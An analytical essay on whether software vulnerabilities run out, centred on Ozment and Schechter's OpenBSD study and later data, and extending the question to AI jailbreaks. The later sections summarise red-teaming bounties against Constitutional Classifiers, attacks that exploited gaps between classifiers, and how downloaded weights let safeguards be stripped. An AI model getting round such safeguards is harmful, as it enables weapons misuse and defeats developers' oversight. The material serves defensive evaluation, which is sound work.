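# Ozment and Schechter's "Milk or Wine" study and whether AI flaws run out

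## The OpenBSD study and the dispute it entered

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to break the software's security. Large programs ship with many of them, and much of the computer security profession works to find them so that vendors can issue patches. Does this work leave fewer flaws to find? If nobody adds code to a program, each sound repair leaves one fewer flaw, but there may be so many that years of repairs remove only a small fraction. Depletion means a lasting fall in the number of flaws left in such a fixed system. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter looked for depletion in OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. They found that reports of old flaws were becoming rarer, though slowly. Developers of AI systems now face a version of the same question when they patch jailbreaks, inputs that get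 a model to give help its developers meant it to refuse.

### Rescorla's challenge

Two years earlier, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla had argued that the search for vulnerabilities might not be worth its cost. Attackers can learn where a hole is from the published patch, and many users install patches late, so disclosure brings a wave of break-ins (at cost C_pub). If the finder keeps quiet, victims suffer only if an attacker later finds the same flaw, which happens with probability p. They then face a period of secret attacks (C_priv) followed by the public wave. Disclosure therefore lowers the expected cost only if p × (C_priv + C_pub) is greater than C_pub. p depends on how large the stock of flaws is. If years of searching barely shrink the stock, a second finder will almost never find the same flaw, so p is close to zero and disclosure does harm. Rescorla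 thought the case for disclosure was weak even if the stock slowly shrinks, because disclosure brings forward costs that would otherwise fall years later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, discovery by an attacker would have to be about 12% more costly than discovery by a well-meaning researcher for disclosure to be worthwhile.

Rescorla used the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a public index of vulnerabilities maintained by the US standards agency NIST. He followed four operating systems from their release dates: Windows NT 4.0 (111 vulnerabilities), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), FreeBSD 4.0 (39) and Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51). A straight line fitted to the quarterly counts had no significant slope for any of them. Exponential decay curves did no better, and the Windows data were too irregular to fit. He then sorted 1,391 vulnerabilities in many programs by the year they entered the code. Of the four year-groups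 from 1997 to 2000, only 1999 showed a clear decline in discoveries. When he pooled all the vulnerabilities, which he knew would exaggerate depletion, he got a half-life of about 2.5 years, the time in which half of them would be found. Restricting the pool to high-severity flaws made the fitted depletion slightly slower. He concluded that he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

Ozment and Schechter describe these results a little differently from Rescorla's 2004 paper. They say he found a falling rate in one of his four systems, Red Hat 6.2, though he noted confounding factors, and that his half-lives ran from 10 months to 3.5 years. In the paper, Rescorla covers Red Hat 7.0, does not accept a decline in any of the four systems as reliable, and gives half-lives of about 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another. Ozment and Schechter may have worked from another version. In both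 accounts, at least three of the four systems had no convincing downward trend.

An early objection came from Oliver Friedrichs, a manager at the security company Symantec, who replied on the Bugtraq mailing list that Rescorla lacked the data to prove his point. Friedrichs suggested the mail program sendmail as a possible counterexample, based on experience and without figures. Ozment (2005) made a stronger objection, about the value of p, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. Ozment went through Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004 and asked the people they credited whether they had worked alone. Of 182 vulnerabilities with a credited finder, at least 14, or 7.7%, had two or three independent finders in the short interval before Microsoft issued its patch. That is too many for a p of nearly zero, but it does not establish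 depletion. Rescorla had allowed for a mixture in which people rediscover a few obvious flaws while a large remainder stays almost untouched, and the Microsoft figures fit that possibility too.

### Dating each flaw from the code

Rescorla had asked for better data, and Ozment and Schechter set out to supply it. ICAT listed the versions that a flaw affected, but people who report flaws rarely test more than two or three versions back, so an old flaw can look new. OpenBSD's developers kept every change to their source code in a public archive, which let researchers trace a flaw to the release where it first appeared.

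Ozment and Schechter had a second reason for choosing OpenBSD. They reasoned that if even a team devoted to removing vulnerabilities had failed to lower the reporting rate, less careful teams would presumably fail too. That argument would have let them generalise from a finding of no decline. But they found a decline, and the same argument does not justify extending that result to Windows or Solaris.

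Ozment and Schechter took version 2.3, released on 19 May 1998, as the baseline. Before version 2.2, the developers had audited the whole system and repaired many holes without announcing them, and in 2.3 they changed how they integrated the X11 windowing software, so 2.3 was the first stable release with consistent records. Ozment and Schechter call the code and flaws already present in that version foundational. A new version followed about every six months. The study covers fifteen versions, from 2.3 to 3.7, and seven and a half years of flaw reports, through 17 November 2005.

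The list of vulnerabilities came from OpenBSD's own security page and four public databases. For each one the researchers fixed two dates:

- The death date is the day of the first public report or the day of the first attempted repair, whichever came earlier.
- The birth date is the release date of the first version with the vulnerable code. Where there was doubt they chose the earliest possible version.

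Ozment and Schechter left out flaws specific to a country or to processors other than the common x86 type. They also left out any flaw that was already gone from the newest release when someone reported it. They kept minor flaws because they had no unbiased way to grade severity.

Counting the vulnerabilities was harder than dating them. People who find one bad stretch of code often find several flaws in it within a week, which conflicts with the statistical models' assumption that discoveries are independent. Ozment and Schechter therefore merged closely related flaws that came to light within a few days of each other. In an earlier study of OpenBSD 2.2, *Software Security Growth Modeling*, Ozment (2005) found that three of seven models fitted acceptably when he merged related flaws, which gave him 68 data points, but none did when he kept them separate, which gave him 79. Outside suppliers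 such as the makers of sendmail also complicated the count, because they often repaired several secret flaws in one update without saying when each had arisen. The 2006 study counts each such bundle as one vulnerability, with the birth date of its youngest identifiable flaw. Ozment and Schechter conceded that this might make the system look more secure than it was and make its vulnerabilities seem to run out faster.

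### A slow decline

They ended up with 140 vulnerabilities, of which 87, or 62%, were foundational. At least 61% of the lines in version 3.7 had not changed since version 2.3, so the 62% does not mean that the old code was unusually bad. The true share of old code is probably higher, because the comparison treated renamed files as new.

The flaws were also long-lived. Of the foundational vulnerabilities reported during the study, half went unreported for at least 961 days (2.6 years) after the baseline release. Some flaws were surely still undiscovered in November 2005, so the real median is longer.

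To test for a decline, Ozment and Schechter first cut the period into two halves of 1,369 days. Foundational reports fell from 58 in the first half (95% confidence interval 43.1 to 72.9) to 28 in the second (17.6 to 38.4). The intervals do not overlap. If the rate had been constant, each report would have been equally likely to fall in either half, and a split at least this uneven would come up by chance about twice in a thousand trials. (The halves add up to 86, one short of the total, which the paper does not explain.)

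The fall was uneven. Only five foundational flaws were reported in the first six months, then twelve in each of the half-years after versions 2.7 and 2.8, around two years in. There were still seven in the half-year after version 3.5. When the researchers divided the study into eighths, the uncertainty was too wide to tell one shape of curve from another. Gaps of 25 days or less between successive reports dropped from 39 in the first half of the study to 13 in the second, while longer gaps hardly changed, at 17 and 18. The fall therefore came from fewer reports in quick succession. Depletion would produce this pattern, but so would searchers ceasing to follow one another into the same parts of the code.

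Their second test was the Laplace test, which Rescorla had also used. If the rate is constant, reports are spread evenly over the period and their average date is near the middle. If reports cluster towards the start, the average date is earlier. The Laplace factor measures how early it is, relative to the variation expected by chance, and a factor below −1.96 indicates a significant decline at the 95% level. For OpenBSD, the test showed signs of a decline by the end of year four and a significant decline by the end of year six. This explains why Ozment, with only four and a half years of reports on version 2.2, could not rule out a constant rate.

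Ozment and Schechter attribute Rescorla's failure to find a decline to the poor dating in ICAT. But Rescorla noted, and Ozment agreed in 2005, that making flaws look younger than they are makes depletion look faster, so correcting the dates should have weakened a decline rather than produced one. Noise in the data might still have hidden a weak trend. A short observation period is a better explanation for FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat 7.0, which had been out for only about three years when Rescorla's data ended. It does not explain the results for Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, which had each been in use for nearly seven years and each had more reported flaws than the 87 in OpenBSD's foundation. The Laplace factor for those two systems did become significant at the very end, but Rescorla set this aside because his records of late discoveries were incomplete. The disagreement is therefore narrower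 than it appears in the two papers, and part of it may reflect a real difference between OpenBSD and commercial systems of the 1990s.

These findings concern the old code, and the newer code showed no clear improvement. Across versions, reported vulnerabilities ranged from 0 to 0.033 per thousand new or altered lines. *The Security of OpenBSD* (2006), Ozment and Schechter's shorter account for practitioners, reports no trend in either direction. Version 2.4 had the highest density, perhaps because it added encryption software that attracts people looking for vulnerabilities. Some of the versions with the lowest densities were recent, and people had had little time to examine them.

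### What the fitted model implies

The third line of evidence came from reliability growth models, which engineers use to estimate future failures from the time gaps between past ones. Ozment and Schechter tried seven models, requiring each to fit the data as a whole and to predict each new gap reasonably well from the gaps before it. Only Musa's logarithmic model passed. One success in seven is weak support for a forecast, but the model is worth examining because it produced the study's best-known number, the share of flaws already found.

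The model has two parameters: r0, the daily rate of reports at the start, and k, the fraction by which each report lowers the rate. After t days,

rate(t) = r0 / (1 + r0·k·t)

expected total(t) = (1/k) · ln(1 + r0·k·t)

Each repair lowers the discovery rate by the same fraction, so the first few lower it most. In Rescorla's exponential model, the rate is instead proportional to the number of flaws left, so the number of flaws is finite and the cumulative count levels off at a definite total. Exponential models did not fit the OpenBSD data.

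In the fitted model, the rate fell from 0.051 reports a day at the start of the study to 0.024 at the end, or from one every 20 days to one every 42. Ozment and Schechter published no forecast, but their two rates are enough to calculate one. The calculation here is not theirs and uses rounded figures. The study lasted 2,738 days, so 0.051/0.024 = 1 + 0.051 × k × 2,738, which gives k ≈ 0.0081. This means each report lowered the rate by about 0.8%. These values imply 94 reports during the study, but 87 occurred, so the forecast is probably a little high.

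| Date | Expected reports since May 1998 | Expected reports since November 2005 | Average gap between reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2005 | 94 | 0 | 42 days |
| May 2013 | 146 | 53 | 64 days |
| Spring 2026 | 204 | about 110 | about 100 days |

The forecast assumes that the foundational code stays in use and that people search for vulnerabilities as they did before 2005, though the researchers had no measure of search effort. It predicts about 53 more foundational vulnerabilities in the seven and a half years after the study. By spring 2026, the number reported since the study ended would reach about 110, more than the study had counted. The predicted total grows logarithmically and has no upper limit, because the rate of reports halves with about every 86 further reports but never reaches zero.

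This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that 67.6% of all foundational vulnerabilities had been found. If 87 is 67.6% of the total, the total is about 129, and about 42 remained to be found. The same fitted model implies more than 42 new reports by 2013 and an unlimited number after that.

The 67.6% figure is the paper's "purification level" of 0.676, for which it cites a 1995 article by the software engineer Jeff Tian. In later course slides, *Software Reliability and Safety*, Tian (2012) defined the purification level as one minus the ratio of the final failure rate to the initial one. It therefore measures the proportional fall in the failure rate, not the share of flaws found. For OpenBSD, this formula gives 1 − 0.024/0.051, or 0.53, and rounding cannot account for the difference from 0.676. Ozment's earlier study of version 2.2 has the same mismatch, giving Musa's model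 a purification level of 0.584 when its rates of 0.059 and 0.031 yield 0.47. Tian's formula does reproduce the printed value for the geometric model in the same table, to within rounding. Ozment added that the formula he used is undefined for "infinite-failure" models, in which the expected total number of failures has no limit. Zeil's university lecture slides, *Software Reliability Modeling* (2012), put the Musa-Okumoto logarithmic model in that class.

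The 2006 paper does not give the formula behind 0.676, so the source of the discrepancy is unknown. But a model that sets no limit on the total number of flaws cannot give the percentage of them found, so the 67.6% should not be read that way. The evidence that the reporting rate fell does not depend on this figure, because neither the comparison of halves nor the Laplace test uses Musa's model.

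Ozment's earlier estimates of this kind were lower than his later count. In the first of his 2005 papers, he fitted two models to the first 30 months of reports on OpenBSD 2.2, which covered 39 flaws. One model estimated that 50 flaws would ever be found, and the other estimated 43, with an upper 95% limit of 57. In his next paper, he extended the period to 54 months and counted 68. He had added two databases, which accounts for some of the increase, but he had also begun merging related flaws, which lowers the count. Ozment later added a note to the first paper saying that depletion began later and went more slowly than he had estimated.

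Ozment became more sceptical of the whole method. In *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2007), he called most work of this kind theoretically unsound, chiefly because it assumes that discoveries are independent. In his doctoral thesis, *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security* (2007), he tested that assumption on eight years of OpenBSD data and found that some types of discovery did depend on earlier ones, even after he had merged the obvious cases. He therefore declined to fit a discovery model, but he still found that the rate of discovery was falling.

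## Software: the case that flaws run out and the case that they do not

OpenBSD's old code has had another twenty years of scrutiny since Ozment and Schechter's study ended. For most of that time people reported fewer flaws each year than before. In 2026 they began searching with AI models, and the number of patches rose sharply. Both changes reflect how hard people were looking as well as how many flaws were left.

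### Evidence that old code gets cleaner

Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 2020 in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They collected 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities over 22 years, 114 of which were found after the original study. The rate fell from about 20 a year up to November 2005 to about 8 a year afterwards, although the developers kept adding code. Vulnerability density, the number of known flaws per million lines of code, fell in every release except version 5.6, which had nine flaws in its new code and six newly detected in code from earlier versions. The density in new code showed no trend, so the improvement came from repairs to old code and not from more careful programming. The Firefox browser showed the same pattern across 1,630 vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020, though with nearly ten times as many flaws per line.

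These densities make recent releases look less flawed than they are. Shi and colleagues could count only flaws found by 2020, so a release from 1999 had two decades of discoveries and one from 2019 had about one year. Half of the OpenBSD flaws took more than 477 days to reach a patch, and a tenth took more than seven years. Measured density would therefore fall from older to newer releases even if all were equally flawed. Growth in the code base also lowers density, because lines that nobody has searched yet add to the total without adding known flaws.

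The ages of the flaws allow a test that avoids both problems (the calculation is not in the paper). Any flaw that was already in version 2.3 and that OpenBSD patched after November 2005 had survived for at least seven and a half years. But 90% of the 263 flaws in the 22-year dataset survived for less than 7.3 years, so at most about 26 can be foundational flaws patched after the original study. On this evidence, the old code yielded far fewer new reports of flaws than the nearly 90 that Ozment and Schechter's fitted model predicts by 2020.

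The figure of 26 is probably too low because Shi and colleagues dated each flaw by the most recent change to any line that its patch altered, so a later edit can make an old flaw look new. In one case, 63 of the 64 affected lines dated to version 6.2 and the other to version 4.5, about eight years earlier. The latest and earliest possible dates agreed for only 38% of the OpenBSD flaws. Ozment and Schechter chose the earliest date in doubtful cases. That rule would give a higher count here, but the count would have to more than triple to match the model.

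Around 2019, Google's Android team began writing more of its new code in languages that prevent memory-safety flaws, which are errors in how a program uses memory, and left most of the old code in place. In *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert reported that such flaws had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% in about five years. In 2025 Google put the share below 20%. If the old code had kept producing flaws at its former rate, the share should have fallen much more slowly. Vander Stoep and Rebert also estimated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. That estimate is weaker evidence because they derived it from average flaw lifetimes, assuming exponential decay, rather than counting the flaws in old code directly.

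AI has brought new supporters to the view that software flaws run out. Bruce Schneier, who writes on computer security, expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has been optimistic about its own browser. Developers can search their code before they release it, and a single repair protects every user who installs it. An attacker needs a flaw that the developers' search missed. If searching becomes cheap and thorough enough, few such flaws may remain, but how few depends on whether a thorough search finds nearly all the flaws in the code.

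### What a falling rate can hide

The number of flaws reported each month depends on how many are left, how hard people search, and how good their tools are at finding the kinds that remain. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and searchers find and report 2% of them a month, or two flaws. If reports later drop to one a month, half the flaws may be gone. But nearly all of them may remain if half the searchers have moved to another program, or if their tools have already found most of the flaws they can find. Ozment and Schechter said they could not correct for changes in effort or tools.

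Shi and colleagues note that people discovered few vulnerabilities in OpenBSD between November 2011 and May 2013. But the flaws that people found later were already in the code during much of that period, and the density of undiscovered flaws, calculated afterwards, did not fall steadily through it. Anyone who judged by the reporting rate in early 2013 might have wrongly concluded that OpenBSD had few flaws left to find.

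Joshua Saxe applies the same objection to searches by AI in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* (2026). He argues that nobody can infer that the flaws are gone just because searches have stopped finding them. A program can be in so many different states that checking all of them is usually impractical. Saxe borrows a comparison from the security researcher Halvar Flake, in which someone who has stopped catching fish in a murky lake may have caught them all, or may need a net instead of a rod.

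A mathematical proof can cover every state of a program, but it establishes only the properties that someone wrote down, under assumptions that may fail. Saxe gives the example of a program proven to handle safe data safely. If the program downloads its data from a trusted website and an attacker takes over the site, the proof still holds but no longer protects anyone.

Saxe also divides flaws into two kinds. Memory errors are flaws whatever the program is for, so a capable model can find and repair them with little help. Other flaws are mismatches between a program and the rules of the organisation that uses it. Suppose a hospital allows only certain doctors to see a set of records, but its software also lets nurses see them. If the rule is nowhere in the code, a model that reads only the code cannot tell that anything is wrong, however capable it is. AI searches could therefore find most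 of the memory errors in a program but few of these mismatches.

None of this shows that flaws never run out. The number of flaws can fall a great deal even if no one can prove that it has reached zero. Saxe still wants developers to fix as many as possible, because that could make attacks on widely used code expensive. But if Saxe is right, a search that finds no flaws does not prove that the software is safe.

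### OpenBSD under AI search

Two OpenBSD flaws that became public in 2026 bear on the original study. One was in how the system handles selective acknowledgement (SACK), a feature of the internet protocol TCP that lets a receiver report gaps in the data it has received. According to OpenBSD's patch notice (2026), the flaw could crash the kernel, the core of the operating system. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found it. Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, puts the computing cost at $20,000 and the repair at three lines of code.

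Press reports called this a 27-year-old bug, but Bluhm (2026) gives its age as 24 in the talk *From Report to Patch, the OpenBSD Errata Process*. Bluhm is one of the developers who prepare OpenBSD's patches. At either age, the flaw probably belongs to the newer code, in which the study found no clear improvement, rather than the foundational code. A flaw that was 27 years old when OpenBSD patched it on 25 March 2026 must have arisen between March 1998 and March 1999, and version 2.3 came out only about eight weeks into that period. An age of 24 would put its origin around 2002.

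The other flaw is much older. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Demonstrate OpenBSD Root Exploit* (2026), a counter in the code that lets programs share memory was too small for the values it might have to hold. The counter dates from 1988 BSD source code, and OpenBSD inherited it without enlarging it. The flaw was therefore present in version 2.3, which makes it foundational, and it went unrepaired for 28 years after that release. Together with a separate kernel flaw, it allowed someone with an ordinary account to take full control of the machine. Calif (2026), the security firm that found it, pairs AI models with human experts in a series on "AI-discovered bugs". The firm filed its OpenBSD code under that series, so AI probably had a part in the discovery.

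A list of old patches at rro.rs includes one for OpenBSD's shared-memory code from February 2004, when the study was still collecting reports. That patch left the counter unchanged. One old flaw does not contradict the 2006 result, because the fitted model declines slowly enough to allow for a new report of a foundational flaw about every 100 days in 2026. Testing the model properly would require tracing every flaw reported in 2026 back to the release that introduced it, as Ozment and Schechter did for the flaws in their study.

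OpenBSD published the repairs for both flaws as reliability fixes, not security fixes. Ozment and Schechter did not rely on OpenBSD's labels alone, so they would probably still have counted a remote crash that made headlines, though not as a foundational flaw. It is less clear whether they would have included the counter flaw. OpenBSD repaired it on 14 September, and Calif published its demonstration a month later. In mid-October the flaw still had no CVE number, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. A count based on labels and CVE numbers would have missed it unless the count also included published research. If the study's sources missed other flaws of this sort, its count of foundational vulnerabilities was too low, though that alone would not produce a false decline.

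The security and reliability labels are unreliable because a small team can patch a bug without working out whether an attacker could use it. Bluhm notes, in discussing severity ratings, that fixing a bug is easier than analysing it. In version 8.0, OpenBSD labelled the fix for a possible out-of-bounds memory write a reliability fix, and it gave the security label to a new tool for updating certificates and time-zone files. The split between the two labels would therefore be a poor measure of how many vulnerabilities there were, and the total number of patches is the safer comparison.

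OpenBSD numbers the patches, or errata, for each release in sequence. The Dutch association NLUUG hosts copies of them, and its lists for versions 7.6, 7.7 and 7.8 show how many had appeared about six months after each release. OpenBSD released version 7.9 on 19 May 2026, and by 14 November its errata page for that version had reached number 54.

| Version | Released | Errata after about six months |
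|---|---|---|
| 7.6 | October 2024 | 14 |
| 7.7 | April 2025 | 13 |
| 7.8 | October 2025 | 33 |
| 7.9 | May 2026 | 54 |

The count roughly quadrupled between version 7.7 and version 7.9. It also accelerated within version 7.9, which had 20 errata in its first four months and 34 in the next two. New code might explain some of the rise, but the rate also rose in version 7.7, whose code hardly changed after release except for the patches. That version had 17 errata in its first seven months, up to early December 2025. By 14 April 2026 the numbering on its OpenBSD page had reached 36, an increase of 19 in a little over four months.

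The reporting rate for version 7.7 nearly doubled over that winter, although the stock of flaws did not grow and, if anything, shrank with each sound patch. Greater effort and better tools are the obvious explanation, but no one has measured either for OpenBSD. Hansteen (2026), in *openssh-10.6 released*, reproduces the release notes for OpenSSH, a remote-login program that OpenBSD's developers also maintain. The notes mention a large number of recent security reports, many of them from AI models or people using them. Since the reporting rate can rise while the stock shrinks, it can also fall when the stock has barely changed. The 2026 surge therefore makes the falling rate from 1998 to 2005 weaker evidence of depletion, but it is not evidence that the stock is endless.

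The number of errata is also a rough measure of the number of flaws. One erratum of 30 September 2026, for the name-server program Unbound, covers 35 CVE numbers. Much of the patched software comes from outside suppliers, so most of these entries provide no evidence about the 1998 code.

OpenBSD's isakmpd, which negotiates the keys for encrypted network connections, shows how long a single program can go on yielding flaws. The list at rro.rs has two patches for it from early 2004. On 7 October 2026 OpenBSD issued another security fix, for what it called "numerous bugs" in the program. The developers also removed some features so that the operating system could restrict what isakmpd is able to do, which would limit the damage from any "undiscovered bugs". Two more patches followed within a month, both for faults that let a remote attacker crash the program.

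### Estimating what is left

The number of flaws found in the Linux kernel can depend heavily on the search method. At Arizona State University, better workflows and training raised the count from about 300 to about 600 and then to about 1,000. The first round alone would not have shown that at least 700 more flaws could be found.

Two independent searches can give such a hint, because the overlap between them carries information about the flaws that neither has found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of animals in a wood from two rounds of trapping. Suppose that one team finds 40 flaws in a program and another finds 30, and that 12 flaws are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it was equally good at finding all the other flaws, its 30 discoveries are 30% of the total, so the total is 100. In general,

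estimated total = (n1 × n2) / overlap

where n1 and n2 are the numbers that each search found. The two teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, which leaves about 42. If only three flaws had been on both lists, the estimate would be 400, with 333 still to find.

The formula assumes that nobody adds or repairs flaws between the two searches, that the teams can tell when they have found the same flaw, that the searches are independent, and that every flaw is equally easy to find. The last assumption almost never holds for software, and the resulting error can be very large. Suppose a program has 50 easy flaws and 1,000 hard ones, and two searches each find 80% of the easy flaws and 1% of the hard ones. Each search finds 50 flaws, 40 easy and 10 hard. About 32 flaws turn up in both searches, nearly all easy. The formula then gives 50 × 50 / 32, or about 78 flaws in total, when there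 are 1,050.

Two searches with the same AI model are especially likely to make this error, since the model will tend to miss the same flaws twice. A large overlap would show that they had found nearly all the flaws that model can find, but the program may contain many more. Searches that use very different methods give a better estimate, but if the teams deliberately search different parts of the program, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

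Few people have measured how often different finders independently discover the same flaw. Ozment's 7.7% for Microsoft covers only the short interval before each patch. The OpenSSH developers have seen "a number of cases" in which a different researcher independently found a flaw that AI tools had already identified, but they give no rate. They concluded that attackers could probably find the same flaws, and they now release repairs more often. Bluhm lists faster rediscovery by AI among the drawbacks of keeping a flaw secret until an agreed release date. These reports count against Rescorla's assumption that a second finder will almost never appear. They are weaker evidence on whether flaws run out, because models may just be rediscovering the same easy flaws.

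The only large figure concerns Linux. Fadilpašić (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its cyber model found and patched nearly 1,000 security issues in the Linux kernel, and adds that people were already discussing a third of them in public. If the model found that third independently, and all flaws were equally easy to find, the public discussions would have covered about a third of the kernel's flaws, leaving two thirds unknown to the public before the model's search. But the model may have drawn on those discussions, and publicly discussed flaws are probably easier to find than the rest. Either would inflate the overlap, so the true share of unknown flaws would be higher than two thirds.

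## AI systems: the case that repeated patching makes them safer

When OpenBSD's developers repair a flaw, they change the few lines of code that cause it. Nobody can repair a jailbreak that way. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, that take their values during training, and engineers cannot pick out the few that let a particular jailbreak through. Developers have four main ways to patch an AI system instead:

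- They can train the model further on its failures, so that it learns to refuse similar requests.
- They can add a classifier safeguard, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones.
- They can attach a small add-on, such as a string of learned numbers that goes in front of every prompt and steers the model towards safer answers.
- They can look for people who keep attempting jailbreaks and ban their accounts. This removes no flaws, but it makes searching for them harder.

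Most of these patches depend on the developer running the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute notes in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that anyone who downloads a model's weights can, with few resources, undo its refusal training and switch off its classifiers. The developer cannot patch the downloaded copy.

Patching could reduce the number of inputs that jailbreak a model, or it could only make them harder to find. For someone who tries inputs at random, jailbreaks get harder to find only if they get rarer. If one attempt in 200,000 works, the search takes 200,000 attempts on average. But attackers usually start with techniques that have worked elsewhere, so a patch that blocks those techniques can make their search much longer even if thousands of unfamiliar ones still work.

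### Why patching might converge

The best-documented example is Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of safeguards that the AI company Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier read each request and the other read each answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe two classes of attack that got past both. The attacks exploited the separation between the classifiers, so the team replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads each answer together with the request. Even if there are endless individual jailbreaks, patching could still run out of flaws to fix if the jailbreaks belong to a limited number of families and one redesign can block a whole family.

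Developers of hosted AI models also see more of the search for flaws than software vendors do, because every attempt passes through their servers, whereas someone looking for a flaw in OpenBSD can search a private copy. In a web post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic proposed investigating users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and updating the classifiers if those users had found a weakness. Retraining can be quick because the classifiers learn from artificial examples, which a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden topics called the "constitution". Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in their paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, argue that engineers can therefore respond to a new threat by editing the list and generating new examples. The fix then reaches every user at once, which avoids the late patching that worried Rescorla.

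Optimists can also argue that most jailbreaks matter little. Making a weapon takes many steps, so an attacker without expertise needs a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests of a given kind. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, which was their best tester's success rate. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. The model understates the attacker's chances, because a real attacker could retry a failed step or switch to another jailbreak.

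### Attacks the defenders already knew

Some of the most impressive figures come from tests against known attacks. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) patched small open models with a learned prefix as long as 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), which adds only 0.003% to Llama-2's parameter count. They first trained the prefix to make the model imitate a safer model's answers, and then to favour those answers over its own. On one model, the patch cut the success rate of three known attack methods from 100% to 0%.

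That is good evidence that those three methods stopped working within the test's query limit, but hardly any evidence about other methods, because the result would be the same whether three or three thousand others still worked. The researchers chose the attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker would look for whatever the patch had missed. Arif and colleagues leave open how well the patch would work against stronger attacks that adapt to it.

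They also found that one patch can weaken another, which matters because flaws run out only if repairs last. On a set of prompts chosen to provoke abusive text, their first patch cut the toxic rate from 100% to 43%. When they trained the same patch further to reduce gender bias, the toxic rate rose to 58%, even though they mixed in examples from the first task. Adding a second prefix after the first raised it to 83%.

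A harder test uses attack techniques absent from the defence's training. Sharma and colleagues assembled thousands of these attacks, and their classifiers stopped over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. But the researchers had written or collected all the attacks themselves. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a classifier-guarded model in February 2025, someone found a universal jailbreak within a week.

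### Paying people to break the classifiers

Before that, Sharma and colleagues had tested an early prototype with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. They invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part over two months. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for finding a jailbreak that would get ten weapons-related questions answered. Usage logs suggest they spent about 4,700 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got all ten questions answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Unlike the OpenBSD study, this test recorded search effort, so a lack of searching cannot explain the lack of discoveries.

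But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, far too much for a real product. The version that did well in the automated tests was more practical, raising refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%, but people had not yet tried to break it for a bounty.

In the February 2025 demonstration, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got all eight questions answered in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, which may have drawn in more effort. The company did not change the classifiers during the demonstration, so it did not test the company's argument about rapid retraining. The demonstration gives a rough estimate of the effort needed to find one universal jailbreak, 3,700 hours of mostly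 unpaid work, but does not show how many others there were.

Cunningham and colleagues later compared four systems. The exchange classifier reads requests and answers together. In the two-stage system, a classifier that uses little compute checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to one that uses more. The final system replaces the first classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity that takes almost no compute. A high-risk flaw is a jailbreak that gets more than five of eight questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

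| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The number of flaws per attempt fell at each redesign, but the counts are small. If the final system had been no better than the two-stage one, testers would still have found one flaw or none about half the time. (This calculation and the others below are not in the sources.) The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three newer systems together, which had 8 flaws in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the two older ones. Chance alone would produce a drop that large about one time in twenty. The organisers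 also changed the conditions for the last two systems by raising the top reward, replacing half the questions and giving testers sample questions with marking guides.

The hours that successful testers reported do not rise steadily. Four universal jailbreaks of the older pair took 27 hours on average, and the only one for the exchange classifier took 100. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks for the last two systems, but the single high-risk flaw in the final system took only 30 hours to find. These results therefore moderately support the claim that jailbreaks became harder to find, at least as measured by attempts. They would support the claim that jailbreaks became scarcer only if the testers had sampled the possible attacks fairly, and there is direct evidence that they did not. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty, using automated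 tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although bounty participants had found none in 569,000 attempts.

The clearest improvement is that the final system needs only 3.5% of the computing that the older pair used. The reduction in wrongly refused requests is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05% with the 2025 paper's 0.38%, but their own version of the older pair wrongly refused only 0.073%.

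### How long an expert needs

The results of a bounty depend on who takes part. The UK AI Security Institute instead has its own specialists attack a system until they find a universal jailbreak, and it records how long they take. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time needed to find one for biological misuse requests rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. The specialists broke the earlier system with a publicly known technique but had to invent a new one for the later system.

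This is the best evidence that jailbreaks have become harder to find, because it measures skilled effort directly. But it covers only two systems, which the institute doesn't name, so they may come from different developers. The institute had also found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so none had run out of them, though their number may have fallen.

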